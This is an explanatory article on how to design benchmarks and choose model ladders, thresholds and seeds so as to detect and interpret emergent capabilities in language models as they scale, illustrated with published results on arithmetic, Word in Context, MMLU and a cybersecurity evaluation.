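# How to design benchmarks that detect emergent capabilities in language models

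## What counts as an emergent capability

An emergent capability of a language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a plot of score against model size, the curve stays flat, often at the level of guessing, and then climbs steeply. Researchers began collecting examples in the early 2020s and have argued since then about what causes the climb. It can come from a new ability, but also from the scoring rule or from a test with too few questions, so detecting emergent capabilities depends largely on designing the test well.

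### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step, over a very large body of text, to lower the loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It would be about 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if that probability were always one tenth.

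How much went into a model is its scale. One can count scale in parameters or in training tokens, but the usual measure is training compute: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions and multiplications, that the training run takes. A rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) connects the three:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding 4. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates a token to the ones before it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026)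 keeps the factor of 6 but adds an attention term that grows with the length of the text.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied the same arithmetic to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the largest, 6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ parameters × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 13-billion-parameter model comes to 2.3 × 10²². This calculation leaves out attention operations, which they put at under 10% of total compute for the models they analysed. A series like this, trained with the same recipe at increasing scale, is called a model ladder.

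Along a ladder, the loss L falls with compute C according to a power law, L ≈ a × C^(−b), which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. Researchers call such a relation a scaling law and use it to estimate a large model's loss before training it.

Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do for a user, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They give the model each task in a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments). The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they can affect its accuracy a lot. The largest GPT-3 got 4.0% of four-digit additions right with no example, 14.0% with one and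 25.5% with several.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Benchmark scores do not always improve as predictably as the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Models below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a single day. The loss averages over an enormous range of text, and any one task is a small part of that range, so performance on the task can change fast while the average barely moves.

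*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that models learn many discrete skills abruptly, each at a different time, and that these small steps combine into a smooth average. The paper also found that when a capability appears varies at random, both between training runs that differ only in their random starting values and between steps of training.

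Most later work uses the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A test has to check separately whether only the larger models have the ability and whether its appearance was unpredictable.

A curve is sharp if the score stays near its floor (zero for free answers, the guessing rate for multiple choice) until some scale and then rises steeply to well above it. This pattern is a jump, and the scale at which the score first passes a stated threshold is the emergence point. How steep the rise must be is a matter of judgement. Ganguli and colleagues also counted the rise on a programming benchmark as abrupt, where Google's models went from 6% to 13% as they doubled in size, after hardly improving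 over two orders of magnitude.

Whether a rise in performance is unpredictable depends on what the forecaster knows and expects, as well as on the shape of the curve. A steep rise is no longer a surprise once somebody finds a quantity that already changes in small models and can be used to predict when the rise will come. A gentle rise can also be a surprise if everyone expected a flat line. A chart with enough models and questions can therefore establish that a rise is sharp, but a claim that it was unpredictable requires a failed attempt to predict it from the small models alone.

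Some researchers think both criteria measure the wrong thing. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) side with a proposal by the complexity scientists David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. Under this proposal, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself internally, so that a description much simpler than the full list of parameters explains the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested for this. The requirement is reasonable, but no benchmark can check it, because benchmarks record only a model's answers. They can still identify jumps in performance that justify examining a model's internal mechanisms.

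### Arithmetic and Word in Context

Wei and colleagues took their cases from published results on several model families. One is an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks, that covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose clearly above it at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA did the same at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. These emergence points differ by a factor of about five on the same test, so an emergence point depends on both the task and the model family.

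The same work lists the scale at which each ability first appeared. A selection, in order of compute:

| Capability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
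| Maths word problems, with reasoning written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These numbers are approximate because each is the scale of the first model that did well, and the true emergence point could lie anywhere between that model and the next smaller one. The two largest GPT-3 models differ by a factor of 14 in compute. The numbers also depend on the accuracy threshold. The entry for three-digit arithmetic is the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 8% of the additions right. With a threshold of 50%, the entry would be the 175-billion-parameter model.

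Word in Context, in the last row, presents two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing earns 50%. In 2020 the best model fine-tuned for the task, meaning trained further on examples of it, reached 76.1%, but the largest GPT-3, given only a few-shot prompt, scored 49.4% on the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the prompt, and none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that compare two pieces of text, and suggested that its architecture might be the cause. GPT-3 processes text in one direction, so each token can draw only on what came before it, and comparing two sentences may require looking back and forth. As a remedy, they proposed a model of similar size that works in both directions.

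The guess was sensible, and Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, seemed to support it: with a one-shot prompt, it stayed at chance at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Then Google trained PaLM, which also processes text in one direction. Performance jumped to above chance between the 62-billion-parameter version, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 540-billion-parameter version, at 2.5 × 10²⁴. The case is persuasive because it compares models within the PaLM family. A comparison with GPT-3 would be weaker, since PaLM differs from it in training data and in other ways besides scale.

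The transition from failure to success was uneven. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with nearly as many parameters as PaLM scored 51.25% with one example, barely better than guessing, and 58.46% with several. GPT-3 had scored 55.3% on the development set, which researchers can use while tuning their prompts, but Wei and colleagues point out that its advantage over guessing disappeared on the held-out test set.

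A flat line up to the largest model available therefore does not show that scaling will fail. In 2020, the Word in Context results showed only that GPT-3, working from a prompt alone, was still at chance on the test questions at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The explanation that blamed its architecture went beyond that evidence, and results with eight times as much compute overturned it. This does not mean that every flat line will eventually turn upward. Wei and colleagues expected that some abilities might never appear, especially on tasks far from anything in the training data, and that others might appear and then level off well short of usefulness.

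### Why developers look for jumps early

Ganguli and colleagues see a safety assurance problem when a developer can forecast the next model's loss but not its abilities. Tests on small models cannot reveal a harmful capability that only large models have. A capability can also go unnoticed in a finished model until someone happens to prompt for it, because the model accepts any input.

In a case from April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, had two of Anthropic's models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment. Anthropic responded by restricting the model to selected partners, who could use it to repair their software first. A developer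 can only prepare this way if it finds the capability before release, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that no public benchmark of the time was hard enough to capture what the model could do.

Outside evidence supports a real advance, but a smaller one than the Firefox figures alone suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found a step up in a field where performance was already rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

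It is harder to tell whether the advance is emergence in the sense of Wei and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train these skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead presents a suspicion, without inside knowledge, that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts. Two successive releases are not a model ladder, and the Firefox result is consistent with either account.

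### Rival explanations of a jump

A benchmark for emergent capabilities has to distinguish between at least five explanations of a steep curve, and more than one can be true at once.

- The model has changed: above a certain scale it carries out a procedure, such as carrying digits in a sum, that smaller models cannot carry out.
- The score hides gradual progress, as when exact match, which gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, treats a sum with one wrong digit like a blank page.
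- The test has too few questions to register a weak ability: with 20 questions, a model that succeeds 2% of the time will score zero in two runs out of three.
- The prompt format suits only the larger models, and the smaller ones fail on the instructions or the answer layout when they could have done the task.
- The training data differ between the models, which may be why PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks that had defeated the larger LaMDA and GPT-3.

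GPT-3's three-digit addition results show how a well-documented experiment can narrow the list of possible explanations for a jump in scores. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems, so the 13-billion-parameter model's 8% score has a standard error of only 0.6 percentage points. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the jump to 80% in the largest model, and neither can the amount of training text, which was the same for every model. A search of that text found only 17 of the 2,000 sums, and the wrong answers often included slips such as a forgotten carry, which look like failed calculation rather than failed recall. The scoring and the prompt could still have contributed to the jump. Only exactly correct answers counted, and on many of the GPT-3 benchmarks larger models gained more from worked examples than smaller ones did, so the few-shot prompt may itself have widened the gap.

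## Choosing the tasks

Nobody knows in advance where on a model ladder a jump will come. If every question is too hard, all the models score at the floor, and if every question is too easy, even the smallest model is already past the jump. A benchmark for emergent capabilities therefore needs tasks that cover a range of difficulty. Designers have built such benchmarks by collecting many unrelated tasks, making one task progressively harder, and combining simple tasks into complex ones.

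### Broad collections

BIG-bench, the source of the arithmetic test on which GPT-3's and LaMDA's scores jumped, is the best-known broad collection of tasks. Its breadth made sense in 2022, when few people could guess which abilities would appear next, but its more than 200 tasks varied a lot in size and scoring. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules researchers used to cut it to a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. They dropped every task that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or a scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater, leaving 23 tasks.

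A benchmark soon becomes too easy if its tasks are chosen because current models fail them. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Guessing also scores well on that benchmark, because 8 of its 23 tasks offer only two answers and another 5 offer at most five. The paper replaces each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests the same skill. This gave strong models room to improve but made most of the tasks too hard for small ones. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model with about 7 billion parameters did significantly better than random answers on 9 of the 23 new tasks. There were only 3 on which it beat a baseline that always gives the task's most common answer.

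A broad collection also produces false alarms. If noise alone creates an apparent jump on 2% of tasks, a collection of 200 will show about four false jumps. Because the tasks have little to do with one another, results on the other tasks are not much help in identifying which jumps are false.

### One task with adjustable difficulty

Extra digits make addition harder without changing the rule, because each one adds a column and another possible carry. Among the GPT-3 models, accuracy on three-digit sums rose from near zero one model size earlier than accuracy on four- and five-digit sums. A series of jumps in the expected order is better evidence than a single jump because it rules out some rival explanations. A model that adds two-digit numbers but fails on five-digit ones has evidently understood the instruction and the answer layout, so misunderstanding them cannot explain the failure.

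The questions are also easy to produce. A large training corpus could easily contain the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a random sample will consist almost entirely of sums the model has never seen.

The number of digits is only a stand-in for difficulty. A LaMDA model with 40 million parameters could add eight-digit numbers once Google had fine-tuned it to write out the steps, so results for each number of digits hold only for the prompt format and training that produced them. The method also works only where a task has a natural scale of difficulty. Word problems can be ranked by their number of steps, and evaluators of the strongest models use the time a task takes a skilled person. Many abilities, such as recognising a toxic comment, have no obvious scale.

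### Composites with known parts

Composite tasks make a task family harder by requiring several skills at once. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composites that chain simple operations together. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another capitalizes a letter, and the composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". A harder composite translates "hola" into English and reverses the result, giving "olleh". Because the designers chose the parts of each composite, they knew beforehand which simple tasks a model should learn first. They scored all the tasks by exact match.

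One study followed models through training instead of comparing finished models of different sizes. It tested about 20 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of each model, all from within the first trillion tokens. It defined the emergence point as the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passes a threshold, which was 80% in the main results. The results table covers ten open models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters.

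To compare two models, one ranks the tasks by emergence point in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's rank in one model and its rank in the other. Identical orders give a ρ of 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. If there are five tasks and two neighbours swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

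Mean agreement across the 45 pairs of models was 0.81. It ranged from 0.64, between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model, to 0.93. Agreement between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, even though Amber trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal's training data contained much more code. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first in every model. Changes of case followed, then word forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of composites and other hard tasks.

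Liu and colleagues may overstate the agreement between models because they rank all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Two models that fail the same hard tasks therefore count as agreeing about them, even though their results give no evidence of when those tasks emerge.

Composites appeared after their parts, or at the same checkpoint, in 54 of 76 cases (the paper does not explain how 38 composites give 76 cases). Ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and there are probably a fair number of them because there were so few checkpoints. In the other 22 cases, the composite appeared before one of its parts 19 times and before both 3 times.

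All three exceptions involve giving a first letter, and the sample questions suggest a reason. The simple task takes the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites take it from a single word. If that difference made the simple task harder, the exceptions come from a flaw in the test. A designer can avoid this by testing each part on the same kind of input it receives in the composite.

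A model that can perform two operations separately may fail to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts, which are small blocks of learned input numbers that make an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation. One block shifts digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits. When the prompt contained two blocks, average accuracy on the combined operation was at most 7.6%. When the model performed one operation per call, with the first result passed to the second call, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

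Separately trained blocks are an artificial case, and the digit blocks usually combined well with operations they had been trained alongside. The experiment still supports the precaution of scoring each part alone, the second step with the correct intermediate result supplied, and the whole task. Evaluators can then tell whether a jump on the whole task came from gaining a missing part or from becoming able to combine parts the model already had.

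A further result from Liu and colleagues supports this. They summarised each task by the model's internal activity while solving it, then predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the curves of composite tasks share something that the curves of their parts lack. The method cannot yet give early warning of a capability, because it takes its summaries from questions that the model answered correctly, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task.

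Only a fraction of the suite is useful for testing very small models. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models of 254 million parameters, three of which were trained on symbolic data before ordinary text. Only 17 tasks reached 80% accuracy in at least one model. The order of emergence correlated at 0.56 to 0.90 between pairs of models, based on 10 to 15 tasks per pair and one training run per model. Those 17 tasks were still more informative than BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement on which all four models levelled off within the first quarter of training.

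But two of the tasks had only six questions each, and one had a single question. Accuracy on a single question is always 0% or 100%, so any improvement on that task will appear as a jump from one to the other, whatever the model has learned.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on how one defines the emergence point. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for nine models, or 36 pairs, under four definitions:

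| A task has emerged when the model reaches | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Half of its own best score on the task | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

The relative definitions do worse because they compare different events. Suppose a small model never scores above 4% on reversing words, while a large one reaches 90%. If the threshold is half of each model's best score, the small model passes at 2%, perhaps through one lucky answer, and the large one passes at 45%, when it can do a good part of the task. The small model's early "emergence" is noise, and it distorts the ranking.

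If this is right, models with similar abilities should correlate strongly under either definition. The two smallest Pythia models do, at 0.91 with the 50% threshold and 0.87 with half of the best score. The correlation between the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and the OLMo-2 model with 13 billion drops from 0.72 with the 50% threshold to 0.09 with half of the best score. But this explanation is incomplete, because the three OLMo-2 models correlate at only 0.43 to 0.58 when the threshold is half of the best score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold marks the moment when the underlying computation starts to work, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

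The practical threshold for a benchmark is a fixed accuracy, well above the guessing rate and stated before anyone looks at the curves. A threshold of 50% is useless on a true-or-false task because guessing reaches it. Requiring a model to reach the threshold at several checkpoints in a row protects against a lucky score. Measuring how sharply accuracy rises requires a separate emergence score.

### When easy and hard questions cancel out

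An average over questions of mixed difficulty can stay flat while the answers underneath it change a great deal. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this on six multiple-choice datasets, using 56 models for the main analysis. For each question they took the probability p that a model gives to the correct option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1, and computed

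s = −(p − 1)²

A perfect answer scores 0, a confident wrong answer scores close to −1, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56. A question's difficulty was its average score over all the models below the jump. The questions were then sorted by difficulty and divided into equal groups, ten for the 14,042 questions of MMLU.

Performance on the hardest questions followed a U-shaped curve, getting worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest questions it improved, declined, and then improved again for good. The two groups moved in opposite directions at first, which kept the average nearly flat, and the average jumped once both improved together. The final upturn on the easy questions came at roughly the same compute as that jump.

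A physics question from MMLU shows how a model can get worse as it learns more. The model must complete a sentence that begins, "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, which is below chance. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". Learning some physics while still overlooking the negation would give a model a reason to prefer the wrong option that it didn't have before.

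Inverse scaling is a decline in performance as models get larger. The usual explanation is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the intended one and that models learn first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given its expected value. The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, and the test questions are bets whose outcome does not match their expected value. Models start near chance and fall below it from about 10²² FLOP.

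Such declines often reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven tasks from a public competition for inverse scaling, and six of the curves turned upward. With one worked example in the prompt, the curves that still showed inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. In contrast, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that resistance to prompt injection (text in the input meant to override the user's instructions) first improved with scale and then got worse.

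Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 questions in standard benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Their share ranged from 3.9% of the questions in the science part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Small models averaged 66.1% on the 115 questions and large ones 41.5%, but some gap was inevitable because the paper selected questions that showed one.

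*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 cases in which the larger of two vision-language models had done worse on a subtask. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap disappeared, but the larger model still did clearly worse in about a quarter of the cases.

Wu and Lo's account of emergence is attractive because it replaces an unexplained flat line with two visible trends, but their way of sorting questions could itself produce part of the contrast between those trends. As models grow they become more confident, so their scores rise on questions where they lean towards the right answer and fall where they lean towards a wrong one. Sorting questions by the scores of those same models puts the two kinds into separate groups. A designer can check for this effect by sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the curves of another.

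Wu and Lo also use the pattern to forecast jumps. They fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then average the two. On MMLU, this method captured a rise that a standard S-shaped curve missed. However, they chose the form of the curves after seeing the U-shapes, and they located the jump by eye. They add that the pattern may not hold for every emergent task. An easier step is to publish results for each question, or at least for each band of difficulty, so that others can see trends hidden by the average.

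### Which tasks to keep

The first requirement is that a task family range enough in difficulty that the smallest model tested passes some tasks and the largest still fails some. A pilot run on those two models is usually enough to check this. Tasks that both models pass can be kept to check the prompt format, but only a few are worth running.

A task also has to give stable scores. The accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of its training, as Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, observed. A difference of one point between two such models means little. They define two quantities:

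signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models with similar training compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, over the last few checkpoints of one model

One study tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio matters, using existing models of several sizes trained on each of 25 text collections. It measured how often a benchmark ranked two small models in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same collections. Across benchmarks, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly.

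A benchmark with more questions is not always better. Sixteen of the 57 MMLU subjects, chosen for their high signal-to-noise ratios, had a better ratio together than the whole benchmark and ordered 2.6% more model pairs correctly. Heineman and colleagues suspected that a low ratio often indicates bad questions. Twenty MMLU subjects have errors in at least 5% of their questions, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak.

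This filter, used carelessly, would remove exactly the tasks that a search for emergence needs. If all the small models score zero, the highest and lowest scores are the same, so the signal is zero and the task looks worthless. Heineman and colleagues were choosing benchmarks for decisions about small models, where rejecting such tasks is correct. For emergence, one should compute the ratio either on models large enough to succeed sometimes or with a continuous score that registers progress before the first correct answer.

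Designers also need to check what a task measures. Social scientists call a quantity that they cannot observe directly, such as openness to experience, a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies two classic checks to language models. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

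The second check is difficult on a model ladder, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns cites work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark scores. A designer should therefore compare models of similar scale, or subtract the trend with scale before computing correlations. Narrower claims also help. One test can support the claim that a model "adds five-digit numbers without writing out the steps", but a claim about "mathematical reasoning" needs several different tests that agree.

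Finally, the questions should be ones no model can have memorised. The effect of leaked questions can look like emergence, because a newer, larger model may have trained on a benchmark published after its smaller predecessors were finished. Even without a leak, success can depend on familiar wording. Kearns notes that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. A reasonable check on an existing benchmark is to compare scores on the original questions with scores on reworded ones.

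For a new benchmark, it is better to publish a program that generates questions, then draw a fresh set for each study and give it to every model in the comparison. This works well for random strings, long sums, and mechanical composites such as translating a word and reversing it. Tasks about world knowledge are unsuitable because they test recall of a limited set of facts, such as the names of capital cities. Fresh questions also don't protect against training on the test task, where a developer has trained the model on material of the same kind. Whether this is a problem depends on which models one compares.

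## Choosing the models and the measure of scale

A jump is visible only when comparing models, and its meaning depends on how those models differ. The models in a model ladder differ only in scale, as far as their builders can manage. The alternative is to compare released models, ordered by training compute. This costs far less and includes much larger models, but the newest and largest ones were usually also trained on better text, and often on more tasks like those in the test.

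Good ladders are scarce. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used five families of open models in *Hinted Scaling Laws* and counted only one, Delphi, as a ladder with a single data recipe. They could not tell how much of their forecasting error came from their method and how much from quirks of the families.

Collections of model scores are plentiful but messy. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. Among base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, a model trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less. They therefore estimated, at each level of compute, the score that 98% of the further-trained models stay below. This upper edge rises smoothly, and developers can use it to see what score current methods can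 reach with a given amount of compute. But the models along the edge were trained with different recipes, so a bend in it is not the emergence point for any single recipe.

Evidence that scale caused a jump in capability has to come from a ladder, a series of models that differ only in scale. A broader collection of models can then show whether the capability appears in other families and at scales the ladder doesn't reach.

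### Published ladders

Research in this field often uses four open sets of models. The compute figures for the first three follow from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Ladder | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Training text | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion, 8 sizes | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² | The same 300 billion tokens for every size | 1 at first |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion, 4 sizes | About 3 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 4 to 6 trillion tokens | 1 |
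| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion, 14 sizes | About 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10²⁰ | 25 different text collections | 3, some cut short |
| Delphi | 447 million to 25 billion, 12 budgets | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ | One mixture of web text, code and mathematics | 3, but 1 at the top |

EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 with 154 checkpoints per model so that others could study what models learn during training. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, which removes one source of variation but means that the smallest model saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Unlike the large models, the small ones have had nearly all the training they can use. A curve across Pythia sizes therefore shows the effect of adding parameters while the amount of text stays fixed, which differs somewhat from the effect of scaling up both.

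OLMo 2 and DataDecide come from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 reaches the highest compute of the four suites, but its four sizes are very few for locating a jump in performance. DataDecide supplied the 25 text collections on which Heineman and colleagues tested their signal-to-noise ratio. It suits comparisons between training texts, but its largest models still score at the floor on many harder tasks.

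Delphi is the most useful of these for emergence. According to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the Marin team trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, giving the small ones more text and the large ones less, to find the best size for each budget. The model on that card is one of these, with 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion training tokens, about one token per parameter. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, or 24 per parameter. Before training it, the team published a forecast of its final loss, based on runs with 300 times less compute, that was accurate to within 0.2%.

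The original ladder had ten compute budgets, most with a single run. Van Adrichem and colleagues added two budgets and enough runs that every budget below 10²³ FLOP had three runs.

### Spacing, range and checkpoints

Nine of Delphi's twelve compute budgets lie below 10²¹ FLOP, where each is on average about twice the one before. The top three are 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems with free-form answers, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the model at 10²³ scored 25.9%. The budgets are therefore closest together where the score barely changes, and the steepest part of the rise lies between two budgets that differ by a factor of ten.

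The wide spacing suited the builders' goal of forecasting the loss, because points far apart fix the straight line of a scaling law better than points close together. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recommends a few well-separated scales for that reason, and uses three. Locating a jump requires closely spaced models, because a wide gap between them leaves the emergence point uncertain.

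Close spacing costs less than one might expect. If the largest model takes C FLOP and each smaller one takes 1/r of the compute of the next, the whole ladder costs about

C × r / (r − 1)

With r = 10 this total is 1.11 × C, and with r = 2 it is 2 × C. So even if compute doubles at each step, the smaller models together take less compute than the largest one. Training a coarse ladder first and then filling in the gap that contains the jump takes even less. On Delphi, two extra models at about 2.2 × 10²² and 4.6 × 10²² FLOP would narrow the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 2, and together they would use 68% of the compute of the largest run.

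The range has to include several models that score at the floor, to establish that the curve was flat, and at least two that score well above it. Delphi also falls short here, because its 25.9% on GSM8K comes from the only training run at that budget, so we can't tell how much of that score is luck.

Checkpoints from the middle of training provide extra data points, but one drawback is that their learning rate, the size of the adjustment made at each training step, has not yet fallen. In Delphi's recipe, the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%, and the loss drops noticeably during that fall. A checkpoint from halfway through therefore does worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. When Lourie and colleagues let the learning rate fall before measuring, the squared error of their extrapolations shrank by 98%. For a fair comparison,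 one can copy a checkpoint and train the copy through its own short decline in learning rate. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) provides over 4,000 checkpoints for testing how much such choices matter, from models of up to 2 billion parameters with varied shapes, learning rates and final declines. It shows that these choices change the recommendations drawn from a scaling law.

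The other drawback is that checkpoints of one run are not independent. Twenty checkpoints show in detail how one model developed, but a quirk of that run affects all twenty. The training text may also change during the run. OLMo 2's last stage switches to a smaller collection with much more mathematics and question-and-answer text, so a jump in a maths score then would have little to do with scale.

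### Random seeds

A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator of a training run. It determines the parameters' starting values and usually the order of the training text. Most published scaling curves use one seed per size, on the assumption that another seed would give much the same result. This is roughly true for the loss, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that it can be badly wrong for a capability near its emergence point.

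They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in the random seed. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that handled the longer sums well and one of networks that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

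A little arithmetic shows how this produces a jump. If a share p of runs succeeds with score s, and the others fail with score f, the average over runs is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and the probability of success, p, rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.9 over five model sizes. The average score then rises evenly from 8% to 72%. With only one run per size, each score is either 0% or 80%, and most such series would show a jump near the middle. By chance, the curve might also go up, down and up again.

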